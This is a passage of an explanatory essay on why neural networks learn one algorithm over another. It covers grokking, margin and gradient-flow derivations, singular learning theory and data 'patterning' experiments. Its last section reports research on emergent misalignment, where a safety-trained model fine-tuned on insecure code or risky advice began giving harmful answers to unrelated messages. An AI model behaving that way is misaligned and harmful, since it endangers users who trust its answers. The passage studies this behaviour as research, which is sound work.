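They found similar clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained 80 versions on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero. With 10% questions, some stayed near zero while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20% questions, all of them scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions. The split mostly reflects whether a version had learned to answer in the required format, so it is evidence of different abilities more than of different algorithms.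 The 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, so we can't tell how much 80 complete training runs would vary.

Zhao and colleagues also returned to the task of turning statements into questions, where the clusters do correspond to different rules. When 90% of the sentences meant to influence which rule the networks learned were centre-embedded, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, following the hierarchical rule, but some scored 0%, following the linear rule. Here, greater capacity made each network apply one rule more consistently, but it also made the networks differ more from one another.

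### When only the seed differs

Training with the same seed gives the same result each time, apart from small rounding differences between computers. So when two runs differ only in their seed and learn different algorithms, the difference can be called chance only if the description of the setup leaves out the starting weights and the data order.

An outcome that seems to depend on chance can become predictable when we describe the starting weights more fully. For example, when the network that outputs (u + v) × x is trained without weight decay, the starting difference between u and v is enough to predict which solution training reaches. There may be a similar quantity in the starting weights of a network that learns the Clock. To find it, we would measure candidate quantities before training, check whether they predict the outcome for new seeds, and then set the best candidate by hand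 to see whether the outcome changes as predicted.

Before starting such a search, it helps to know which part of the seed matters. Li and colleagues could tell because they varied starting weights and data order separately. Changing one while keeping the other fixed often moved a network's score on the separating strings by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The two had about equal influence. Networks with the same starting weights sometimes ended with very different scores, so no property of the starting weights alone could predict all these outcomes.

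A run's outcome may also have no short explanation. If tiny changes in the weights or the data order can change which algorithm a run learns, the only reliable way to predict the result may be to train the network. We can still explain why 60% of runs learn algorithm A under one setting and 20% under another. For a single run, we should say that the seed made the difference, but that nobody knows which feature of the seed mattered.

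### The evidence that networks converge

The evidence so far suggests that the outcome of training varies easily, but a large literature also documents similarities between trained networks. Simon and colleagues review studies that found similar representations in networks with different starting weights, widths, architectures and training tasks, and even between vision models and language models. The similarity grows as models get larger and perform better. Image generators with different designs can also produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. One proposed explanation is that the data share a structure that any successful network has to capture. If so, differences between seeds might matter mainly in small networks and on artificial tasks.

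Simon and colleagues caution that the extent of this convergence is uncertain and depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two problems with common measures. They give unrelated networks a score above zero, by an amount that depends on the networks' width. Also, when researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, deeper networks score higher simply because they have more pairs to choose from. After correcting for both problems, the paper found little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges, though the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

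*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates relationships between inputs from the exact distances between them. In models that handle images and language, it finds that relationships converge both among neighbours and across the whole arrangement, even after correction, while distances converge much less. The two papers therefore agree about neighbours but disagree about the larger structure.

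Neither kind of similarity shows that two networks run the same algorithm. Clock and Pizza networks both place the numbers on circles, so their representations of the inputs could match closely even though the networks use them differently. Two Clock networks can also have different representations. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11. On the circle with k = 5, where consecutive numbers lie 150° apart, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7. The two circles would score low on a similarity measure based on neighbours, although both networks add by rotation.

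## Deriving the algorithm from the loss, the architecture and the data

Training many networks can show that a setting makes the Clock more common, but not why. For a few simple networks, researchers have used the equations of training to work out what it will produce. We did this for the network with two weights, using the equal gradients to derive a formula for the final weights. Deriving an algorithm is much harder, and every derivation below relies on simplifying assumptions. Some also prove only that an algorithm is the best solution by some measure, which doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

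### Speed

The simplest derivations concern deep linear networks, which have several layers but apply no nonlinear function between them. Suppose part of such a network must learn a number s as the product of two weights, a × b, with the loss ½(s − ab)². If the two weights start equal, their product m changes at the rate

dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

While the product m is small, it grows faster the larger its target s is. Suppose two such products start at 0.0001, with targets of 2 and 1. The first gets halfway to its target at time 2.5, when the second has covered only 1.4% of the distance. The second gets halfway at time 4.6. If a single weight replaced each product, both would get halfway at the same time, so the order depends on the network's depth as well as the data.

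In a full linear network, s becomes the strength of a pattern that links inputs to outputs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2013 paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli with showing that these networks learn such patterns one after another.

A linear network with enough neurons eventually learns all the patterns, so their strength explains when it learns each one but not why it learns one instead of another. Speed can affect the final outcome when two routes through a network could do the same job. Suppose two routes contribute m₁ and m₂ to an output that should equal 1, and the first grows at twice the rate:

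dm₁/dt = 4m₁(1 − m₁ − m₂)

dm₂/dt = 2m₂(1 − m₁ − m₂)

If both start at 0.01, they stop growing when m₁ is 0.90 and m₂ is 0.10. If both start at 0.0001, they stop at 0.99 and 0.01. The slower route could have removed all the error on its own, but the faster route removed the error that would have made the slower one grow.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends this kind of analysis to linear networks with gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each input so that the network can compute nonlinear functions. The paper shows that, other things being equal, a connection learns faster if it carries stronger patterns or belongs to more of the routes from input to output.

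This theory was tested on a network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, trained on 28 of the 49 possible pairings. Each group appeared in only four of the trained pairings, and all of them passed through the same middle layer. The theory predicts that the patterns in the middle layer's weights will become √7, or about 2.6, times as strong as those in the outer layers, and simulations agreed well. The network also handled the 21 untrained pairings perfectly, because it had learned one internal representation for all the input groups.

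Saxe and colleagues describe learning as a race with a bias towards shared representations. But in this test the gates forced every combination through the shared layer, so the test is better evidence for the predicted learning speeds than for the bias. The derivation also takes the gates as given. In an ordinary network, training determines which parts respond to which inputs, and that is much of what we want to explain.

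Speed also can't be the whole explanation for modular addition, because the network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned the table first but ended up using rotation.

### Efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network would replace an algorithm that already works. A circuit that gives the right answers can still lower the loss by raising the scores of those answers, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training can reduce the loss plus the penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

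Rotation's efficiency shouldn't depend on the number of training pairs, because the same circuit works for all of them. A table has to store each new pair, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows. As an invented example, suppose that increasing the right answer's lead by 1 adds 300 to the sum of the squared weights if the network uses rotation, and 0.2 per training pair if it uses a table. With 1,000 pairs, the table adds 200, so it is more efficient than rotation. With 3,830 pairs, it adds 766, so it is less efficient. The two are equally efficient at 1,500 pairs, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

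They tested four predictions, mostly on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

1. **Cost.** To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers. To isolate rotation, they used large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the networks' scores came from the waves that rotation uses. As predicted, memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores as the dataset grew, while rotation networks did not.
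2. **Reversal.** If a network has learned rotation and then continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing. Its accuracy on unseen pairs did fall to nearly zero, with a sharp boundary between the dataset sizes that caused this and those that did not. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
3. **Weight decay.** Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it shouldn't move the critical size. The results for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.
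4. **Partial grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and a middling accuracy on unseen pairs. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly finished this way. One example reached 83%.

Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory. The only change was to remove training pairs, and rotation still gave the right answer for every pair that remained. Someone who thought networks keep a general algorithm once they find it would have predicted no change. Partial grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory also allowed each run to settle on one circuit instead. The efficiency test depends on the assumption that random answers are as hard to memorize as real sums. Its results also varied widely between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some rotation networks.

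This explains well why the network ended up with rotation rather than a table. It relies on a quantity that we can measure for both algorithms, and changing the dataset's size changes the outcome as predicted. But it doesn't explain why rotation takes longer to learn. To reproduce grokking in a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues had to assume that rotation is learned more slowly. They represented each circuit's strength as a product of two numbers and started one of rotation's numbers much lower.

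The explanation also depends on weight decay, but other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although grokking is then slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

### Why circles?

The same argument applies to any algorithm that gives the right answer for every pair without storing the pairs, so it doesn't explain why networks learn to add with waves and circles. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method is the best solution for one kind of network.

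Their network has one hidden layer, and each neuron adds its two inputs and squares the result. For the numbers a and b, a neuron contributes

(u_a + v_b)² × w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of weights with one entry for each number. Expanding the square gives u_a² + 2u_av_b + v_b². The terms u_a² and v_b² each depend on only one of the two numbers, so on average they don't help to identify the sum. All the useful work comes from 2u_av_b.

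We can rewrite u, v and w as sums of waves. A wave in one list helps only if the other two lists contain waves of the same frequency. If the waves line up as well as possible, the neuron's average benefit is proportional to

U₁V₁W₁ + U₂V₂W₂ + …

where U₁ is the strength of the first frequency in u, and so on. Suppose the squared strengths in each list must add up to 1. A neuron that uses one frequency has a benefit of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides each list equally between two frequencies, every strength is 0.71 and the total benefit is only 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71. A neuron of a given size therefore does best with a single frequency.

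The proof concerns the margin, which is the smallest lead the right answer has over the best wrong answer on any training pair. Since every pair matters equally in modular addition, Morwani and colleagues could show that the best network gives the right answer the same lead on every pair. This let them find the best neurons using averages and then combine them into a network.

The best network uses every frequency, because adding circles widens the margin. On the 12-hour clock, if we keep the right answer's total score at 1, its smallest lead rises from 0.13 with one circle to 0.5 with two (k = 1 and k = 5). Dividing the score equally among all values of k from 1 to 11 raises the lead to 1.09.

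The theorem assumes that the network trains on every possible pair and has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. It also assumes a very weak penalty on the weights, based on the cubes of the neurons' sizes rather than the usual squares. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with that penalty and found that its margin approached the predicted maximum. Neurons in a more standard network, trained with ordinary weight decay, also specialized in single frequencies.

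Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of the 56 distinct frequencies, so the theorem doesn't describe it exactly. It had a different architecture and was trained on only 30% of the pairs. The penalty may matter too, because ordinary weight decay penalizes a few large neurons less than many small ones that produce the same total score, which could favor using fewer frequencies.

### The best solution and the one training reaches

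Morwani and colleagues give an example of a network that adds correctly without such waves. They say that training doesn't reach such networks because they have smaller margins. But this doesn't follow from the theorem, which describes the lowest possible value of the loss plus the penalty, not the path that training takes.

With weight decay, the network with two weights moves towards its best solution so slowly that 100 updates after starting at u = 1 and v = 0, its weights are still about 1.95 and 1.05. A larger network might also get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. The networks that Morwani and colleagues trained did approach the best margin in experiments, but this isn't part of the proof.

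Kunin and colleagues study the path itself. They consider two-layer networks whose weights all start extremely close to zero. At first, every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output much. The analysis then alternates between two steps:

1. **The dormant neurons change direction.** Each one adjusts the relative sizes of its weights so that its output matches the remaining error better. This happens much faster than the neuron grows, so the loss hardly changes.
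2. **A neuron becomes active.** The first neuron to grow large enough starts to affect the output. It and any other active neurons then quickly reduce the loss as far as they can, which leaves a smaller error for the dormant neurons to match.

Repeating these steps produces a loss curve with plateaus and sudden drops, like the curves for the product of three numbers.

For modular addition with squaring neurons, the match between a dormant neuron and the error takes the same form as the benefit in the previous section, apart from a factor for how strongly the inputs contain each frequency, so the match is greatest when the neuron uses one frequency. Kunin and colleagues also prove that the match has no lower local maxima where a neuron could get stuck, so from almost any starting direction, a neuron that keeps improving its match ends up with a single frequency. Unlike the theorem about margins,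 this result explains how training leads neurons to a single frequency.

### Which frequencies come first

The theory of Kunin and colleagues also predicts the order in which a network learns frequencies. They represented each number by shifting a fixed list of values by that many places. Networks should first learn whichever frequency is strongest in that list.

They tested this with p = 20 and a list made from three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning a frequency of strength s should reduce the loss by s²/p, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and then to 0. The time needed to learn a frequency should scale with 1/s³, so a frequency with half the strength should take about eight times as long if the dormant neurons are the same size. The network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory closely followed the real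 training run.

Most experiments on modular addition represent each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Every frequency is equally strong in that list, so the data can't determine which ones a network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for this representation and with suitably random starting weights, a neuron is equally likely to learn any of the available frequencies. Under some conditions, the neuron almost always learns the frequency that is strongest at the start, while the others become exponentially weaker. Different seeds should therefore lead to different frequencies, and we could predict a neuron's frequency by measuring its starting weights.

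In Kunin and colleagues' derivation, the learned scores depend on the sum of a and b but not on the distance between them, as they do in the Clock. The derivation doesn't explain why a transformer learns the Clock rather than the Pizza, because it concerns a much simpler architecture with a particular nonlinear function.

The analysis by Kunin and colleagues also can't explain grokking, because the network trains on every pair, leaving none unseen. The theoretical analysis in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) replaces their squared error with the standard loss for choosing among answers, but it also covers training on all the pairs. The calculations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also require small weights, although the paper's experiments suggest that the terms kept in the calculations are enough for a network to get unseen pairs right.

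### Longer sums and other operations

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from adding two numbers to combining a sequence of k elements from any finite group. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The order of these operations can affect the result, unlike the order of numbers in a sum.

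For a general group, matrices called irreducible representations take the place of waves. A one-dimensional representation is a single number for each operation, while a two-dimensional one is a 2 × 2 matrix. Marchetti and colleagues prove that dormant neurons match the error best by specializing in whichever unlearned representation has the highest value of

s^(k+1) / (Cd)^((k−1)/2)

where s measures how strongly the inputs contain the representation, d is its dimension, and C is 1 if it is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise.

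Suppose a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional representation both have s = 1 and C = 1. Their values are 1 and 0.71 for sequences of two elements, and 1 and 0.04 for sequences of ten. Networks should therefore favour low-dimensional representations more strongly on longer sequences. Earlier researchers had suspected such an order but found it hard to detect, and Marchetti and colleagues point out that those earlier studies used only sequences of two.

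Longer sequences also require more neurons. For modular addition, the construction that Marchetti and colleagues use needs

(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊p/2⌋

neurons in a two-layer network, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. With p = 10, that is 30 neurons for two numbers but 1,120 for six. In 2,205 training runs with different values of p, sequence lengths and widths, the number of neurons that networks needed to learn the task perfectly grew in line with this formula. Some networks that were too narrow still performed well by finding partial solutions.

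Deeper architectures can avoid this growth by combining a few elements at a time. A recurrent network could add each new element to a running total, while a network with more layers could combine pairs, then pairs of pairs, handling eight elements in three steps. Marchetti and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for both methods, but they don't prove that either method is optimal or that training finds it. They have some experimental evidence for recurrent networks, which learned representations one at a time and kept them largely separate, as the construction does.

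### Free energy

Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, compares whole regions of possible weights. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it receives data. A region becomes more probable if its weights fit the data well, and also if it contains many settings that fit almost equally well.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the second of these. Let V be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value in the region. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In the network with two weights, the solutions form a line, and the weights with a loss below ε form a strip around it. Dividing ε by four halves the strip's width, so λ is ½. If there were only one solution, these weights would form an oval around it. Dividing ε by four would divide the oval's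 area by four, so λ would be 1. A lower λ means we can vary the weights more freely without losing accuracy.

After n examples, an average loss of L multiplies a region's probability by e^(−nL), if the loss is the usual one for predicted probabilities. The data can't yet distinguish losses that differ by much less than 1/n, so the volume that matters is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

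F = nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.01 and λ = 20.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 246 | 284 |
| 14,000 | 328 | 331 |
| 15,000 | 348 | 342 |
| 100,000 | 2,058 | 1,230 |

The simple solution is more probable until n is about 14,000. After that, the complex solution's lower loss outweighs its higher λ. The change is abrupt because a small difference in free energy makes a large difference in probability. At 14,000 examples, the simple solution is about 25 times as probable as the complex one, but at 15,000 the complex solution is about 300 times as probable. In the theory, such a change is called a phase transition.

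If two algorithms fit the data equally well, nL is the same for both and the one with the lower λ is more probable. To use this to explain why a network learned the Clock rather than the Pizza, we would have to estimate λ for each. We shouldn't assume that a low λ is the same as efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense. In the network with two weights, every solution on the line has the same λ, but the solution with two equal weights has the smallest sum of squares.

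### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this theory to study how structures such as induction heads form. It conjectures that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in the theory's sense.

One objection is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian. It follows one path through the weights, while the free energy describes a probability distribution over all possible weights. Hoogland and colleagues concede that the closest physical analogy to a training run is a single particle, and that physicists wouldn't speak of a phase transition in one. They think changes during training are still related to phase transitions in the distribution, because both depend on the shape of the loss as a function of the weights.

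Their evidence comes from toy models of superposition, small networks that have to store more features than they have neurons. They report that researchers have checked the details of the relationship by hand in these models, and they present its extension to other networks as a conjecture to test. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, added in a comment that the learning coefficient also seemed to reveal a change in the toy models before their performance did.

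In a later review of the proposal, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the theory did not yet explain how ideal Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent, or what makes architectures such as transformers work so well. She suggested that researchers might replace Bayesian inference in the theory with a method that a computer could carry out. She was still optimistic that the theory would explain deep learning if researchers filled both gaps.

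Two networks from earlier sections show that the objection is serious. Without weight decay, the solution the two-weight network reaches depends on its initial weights. All its solutions have the same L and λ, so the free energy can't explain which one the network reaches. The modular addition network changed from a table to rotation while n stayed fixed, so growth in n can't have caused the change.

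The reply about the shape of the loss could still be right in many cases. A region with a low λ has more settings of the weights with nearly the lowest loss, which may make it easier for training to find and harder to leave. But this is a claim about gradient descent that the free energy formula doesn't prove.

### How far the derivations reach

The model closest to a language model that Kunin and colleagues analyze is a transformer that contains only attention and lacks the usual nonlinear step for choosing where to attend. It is given pairs of inputs and outputs related by an unknown linear rule, and has to predict the output for a new input. The theory predicts that the attention heads will learn the directions in which the inputs vary most, one at a time, and this closely matches what happens in training. The theory therefore derives a simple kind of in-context learning, but not induction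 heads.

They say that their theory's main limitation is that it covers only two-layer networks. Real loss curves also don't always have visible steps, although a smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too. They suggest that weight decay could preserve in-context learning because induction heads are more efficient than memorization on a large dataset, but they did not test this. Efficiency is harder to define in a language model, where many circuits each contribute something and none predicts all the training data. Their account of grokking relies on a clear gap between an efficient group of circuits that is learned slowly and an inefficient group that is learned quickly, but a language model may have circuits everywhere in between.

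Simon and colleagues compare solvable cases like these to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to calculate and helps physicists understand more complicated systems. But they expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this for the sake of a simple theory. We may therefore be unable to get a theory of large models by gradually extending the derivations for modular addition. Their open directions range from predicting scaling laws to eliminating the need to tune settings such as the learning rate. Success at either would not by itself be enough to determine which algorithm a network will learn.

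Nobody has derived which algorithm a transformer will learn, even for adding a long sequence of numbers. Marchetti and colleagues describe three possibilities: combining the numbers one at a time, combining them in pairs, or using an algebraic shortcut that needs only a fixed number of layers. They leave open when training would lead to the shortcut rather than the other two.

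## Predicting and choosing what a network will learn

Even without a full derivation, we can test an account of why a network learned an algorithm. We can use it to predict, before training, which algorithm a network will learn, or to choose a change in training that should produce a different one. Researchers usually explain a result after seeing it, when it is easier to find an explanation that fits.

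Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid that keeps its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long. He predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. The prediction was good evidence for his account because few people would otherwise have expected such a moth.

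A correct prediction about what a network will learn is stronger evidence for an account of training when the result would have been less likely if the account were wrong. Suppose a network has a 90% chance of learning some algorithm if the account is right, and the network does learn it. If the chance would have been 80% with the account wrong, the result favours the account by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. If the chance would have been 10%, the result favours it by 9 to 1.

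### Running the test

Before training, we write down which algorithm we expect, which alternative it should replace, and in what share of runs. We also decide how to classify the trained networks and what would count as failure. Then we train one group of networks on data changed as the account recommends, and a control group on data changed just as much without using the account, and compare the two.

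An invented example shows why the control matters. An account recommends giving some bracket strings more weight so that more networks learn the nesting rule rather than the counting rule. The results are:

| Training data | Runs that learned to nest |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 of 50 |
| Reweighted at random | 24 of 50 |
| Reweighted as the account recommends | 32 of 50 |

The recommended weights raised the share by 34 percentage points over the unchanged data, with a 95% interval of about 18 points either way. But random weights also raised it, perhaps because any reweighting makes the data less varied. The recommended weights raised it only 16 points more than the random ones did, and the interval of 19 points either way includes zero. We would have evidence that reweighting matters, but not that the account was right about which strings to reweight.

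We can make the control simply by shuffling the recommended weights among the examples. If the recommended weights are mostly higher for long strings, we should shuffle only among strings of similar length, because otherwise length could explain the difference.

Deciding in advance what counts as failure is also important. Biderman and colleagues praise the researchers behind the Pythia models for predicting that models would be more likely to memorize data from late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Improving methods after a failed test may well be good science, but if researchers do this after every failure and stop after every success, they are very unlikely to reject an account.

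### Turning a measurement into a recipe

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet use singular learning theory to work out which changes in the data should produce a chosen outcome. They begin with a quantity φ that describes the network, such as the local learning coefficient of a solution. They average φ over many settings of the weights near the trained ones, counting settings that fit the data better more heavily. The susceptibility of φ to a training example x measures how quickly this average changes as x gets more weight. Apart from a constant factor, it is

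χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L)

where ℓ_x is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and Cov is their covariance over the nearby settings.

For example, suppose there are only two nearby settings, equally probable. In the first, φ is 1 and the loss on x is 0.2 above the average loss. In the second, φ is 3 and the loss on x is 0.6 above the average loss. The covariance is 0.2, so the susceptibility is −0.2. Giving x more weight makes the second setting less probable, because its loss on x is higher, so the average of φ falls. This calculation doesn't require retraining the network without x. Wang and Murfet find the nearby settings by continuing gradient descent from the trained weights with random noise added.

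If we put the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each example, then a small change dh in the examples' weights changes the quantities by

dμ = χ dh

To choose the data, we reverse this. We decide on the change dμ that we want and calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data, measured by the sum of squares, that should have the desired effect.

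Suppose there are four equally common groups of bracket strings. In the theory, a solution with a lower local learning coefficient λ is more probable, so to favour nesting over counting, we aim to lower nesting's λ by 0.1 and raise counting's by 0.1.

| Group | Susceptibility of λ for nesting | Susceptibility of λ for counting | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +0.05 |
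| C | 0 | 1 | +0.05 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |

We could get the same effect by moving 0.1 from group A to group C, but the sum of the squared changes would be 0.02 instead of 0.01. Like influence functions, the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, which is safe only for small changes.

### Growing an induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. They measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 heads to each token and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The second-strongest pattern, which earlier research had linked to induction, connects tokens that complete a repeated pair with the heads of the induction circuit rather than with the rest of the model.

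They then multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each factor. With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated tokens more strongly. Models with a factor of 1 usually had one induction head, whereas those with a factor of 4 often had three.

All of this agrees with the prediction, but the test wasn't very severe. Anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect fewer of them in a model that gets no reward for copying. Şahin and colleagues suppressed these heads without calculating any susceptibilities, and compared the result with a random control. Wang and Murfet report no comparison with unguided weights.

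Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. With that much computation, someone could have trained about 500 models on different mixtures of data and kept the one they liked best, so a search with an equal compute budget would be another useful control. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint grows only in proportion to the model's size.

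### Choosing between nesting and counting

Their second experiment is a better test, because few people would have guessed the result. Wang and Murfet returned to the bracket task of Li and colleagues, where some networks learn to check nesting and others learn to count. They measured the susceptibilities of 30 of those networks to 1,024 training strings, and compared the three networks that nested best with the three that nested worst. Two kinds of string stood out:

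- **Almost nested.** These strings would be balanced without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Giving them more weight should raise λ for nesting, so more networks should learn to count.
- **Almost equal.** These have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead for most of the string, as in "))()". They should raise λ for counting, so more networks should learn to nest.

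Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them to the training data doesn't give the network any example on which one rule is right and the other wrong. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the unbalanced strings in the data with strings of one kind or the other, and trained 100 networks on each version. On the strings that separate the rules, where a higher score means more nesting, the averages were:

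| Training data | Predicted effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | More counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | More nesting | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings learned to count. The two changes had opposite effects, so replacing some of the data cannot alone explain either result. Each version is therefore a partial control for the other, but the changes differed in size. Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 strings and added two copies of each new string to make the first version, and removed 67,100 and added four copies of each to make the second. Copying randomly chosen unbalanced strings equally often would have made a better control.

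Wang and Murfet also measured λ in 15 networks to check whether the data worked for the reason the theory gives. As intended, the almost-nested strings raised λ for nesting and hardly changed it for counting. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for every network, most of all for those that nested. These strings had made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for the linear approximation.

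The step from susceptibilities to a prediction about λ failed, although the final scores alone would have looked like a complete success. The theory's central claim survived, because the rule whose λ fell further became more common. The result also bears on the objection that gradient descent isn't Bayesian. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference is still a hypothesis, but here a calculation about probable weights correctly predicted how gradient descent would respond.

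### A larger model and a less exact target

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In open datasets of this kind, the preferred answer is longer 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models tend to amplify this into a strong preference for length.

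They aimed to make the model do worse on comparisons where style favours the right answer and better on those where it favours the wrong one. They calculated a weight for every training pair and trained the model again. These are the average accuracies over five seeds:

| Comparison | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6 | 73.6 |
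| Both answers have the same style | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4 | 56.6 |

The model became much less biased. When style favoured the worse answer, it had done worse than guessing, and now it did better. But it didn't get better at judging content, since its accuracy fell slightly when both answers had the same style. The researchers also set the target using the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

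As a side effect, the weights made the model much worse at recognizing good answers to harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it by removing the effect of those pairs. This is evidence that the weights carry information about the data, since a search over random mixtures would not have identified the pairs responsible.

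Nobody has identified the algorithm this model uses to score answers, before or after the change. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can choose a behaviour at this size, but not that they can choose an algorithm. The bracket networks and the small networks in which Singh and colleagues made in-context learning persist are still better evidence that they can.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

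Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Researchers call this surprising and much-discussed result emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice.

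*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published considered it highly unexpected. Their understanding of fine-tuning had therefore not enabled them to predict it.

The question is why the model learned to behave badly in general, when behaving badly only in the subject it trained on would also have fit the fine-tuning data. Soligo and colleagues addressed this question in their 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the paper, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

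This answer has the right form, because it names the alternative and gives quantities that differ between the two solutions. But those differences don't necessarily cause the model to learn one solution rather than the other. The explanation passes the interventionist test only if changing the solutions' relative efficiency or stability changes which one the model learns, as removing training pairs did for rotation and the lookup table, and both solutions still fit the data. If we added good advice on other subjects, for example, the model might well learn the narrow solution, but only because the general one no longer fitted the data.

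Zhang and colleagues tested a different possible cause, the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, so a model could look better simply because it had learned less. They therefore looked for a run that behaved better in general than another despite having a lower training loss, and found no meaningful differences of this kind. The general solution doesn't seem to depend on one particular schedule, but the runs may all have reached much the same solution, and we can't tell why from this experiment.

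Another experiment compared models fine-tuned on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum with models fine-tuned on the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both datasets made the models more misaligned in general, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Part of the effect therefore doesn't require bad answers. Fine-tuning on anything may weaken earlier safety training, which an explanation based only on harmful content would miss.

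*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, identifies a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model it examined. Strengthening the feature made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. These results are good evidence about how the finished models work. To show that the feature explains why the models learned the general solution, researchers would have to suppress it during fine-tuning and check whether the models learn the narrow solution instead.

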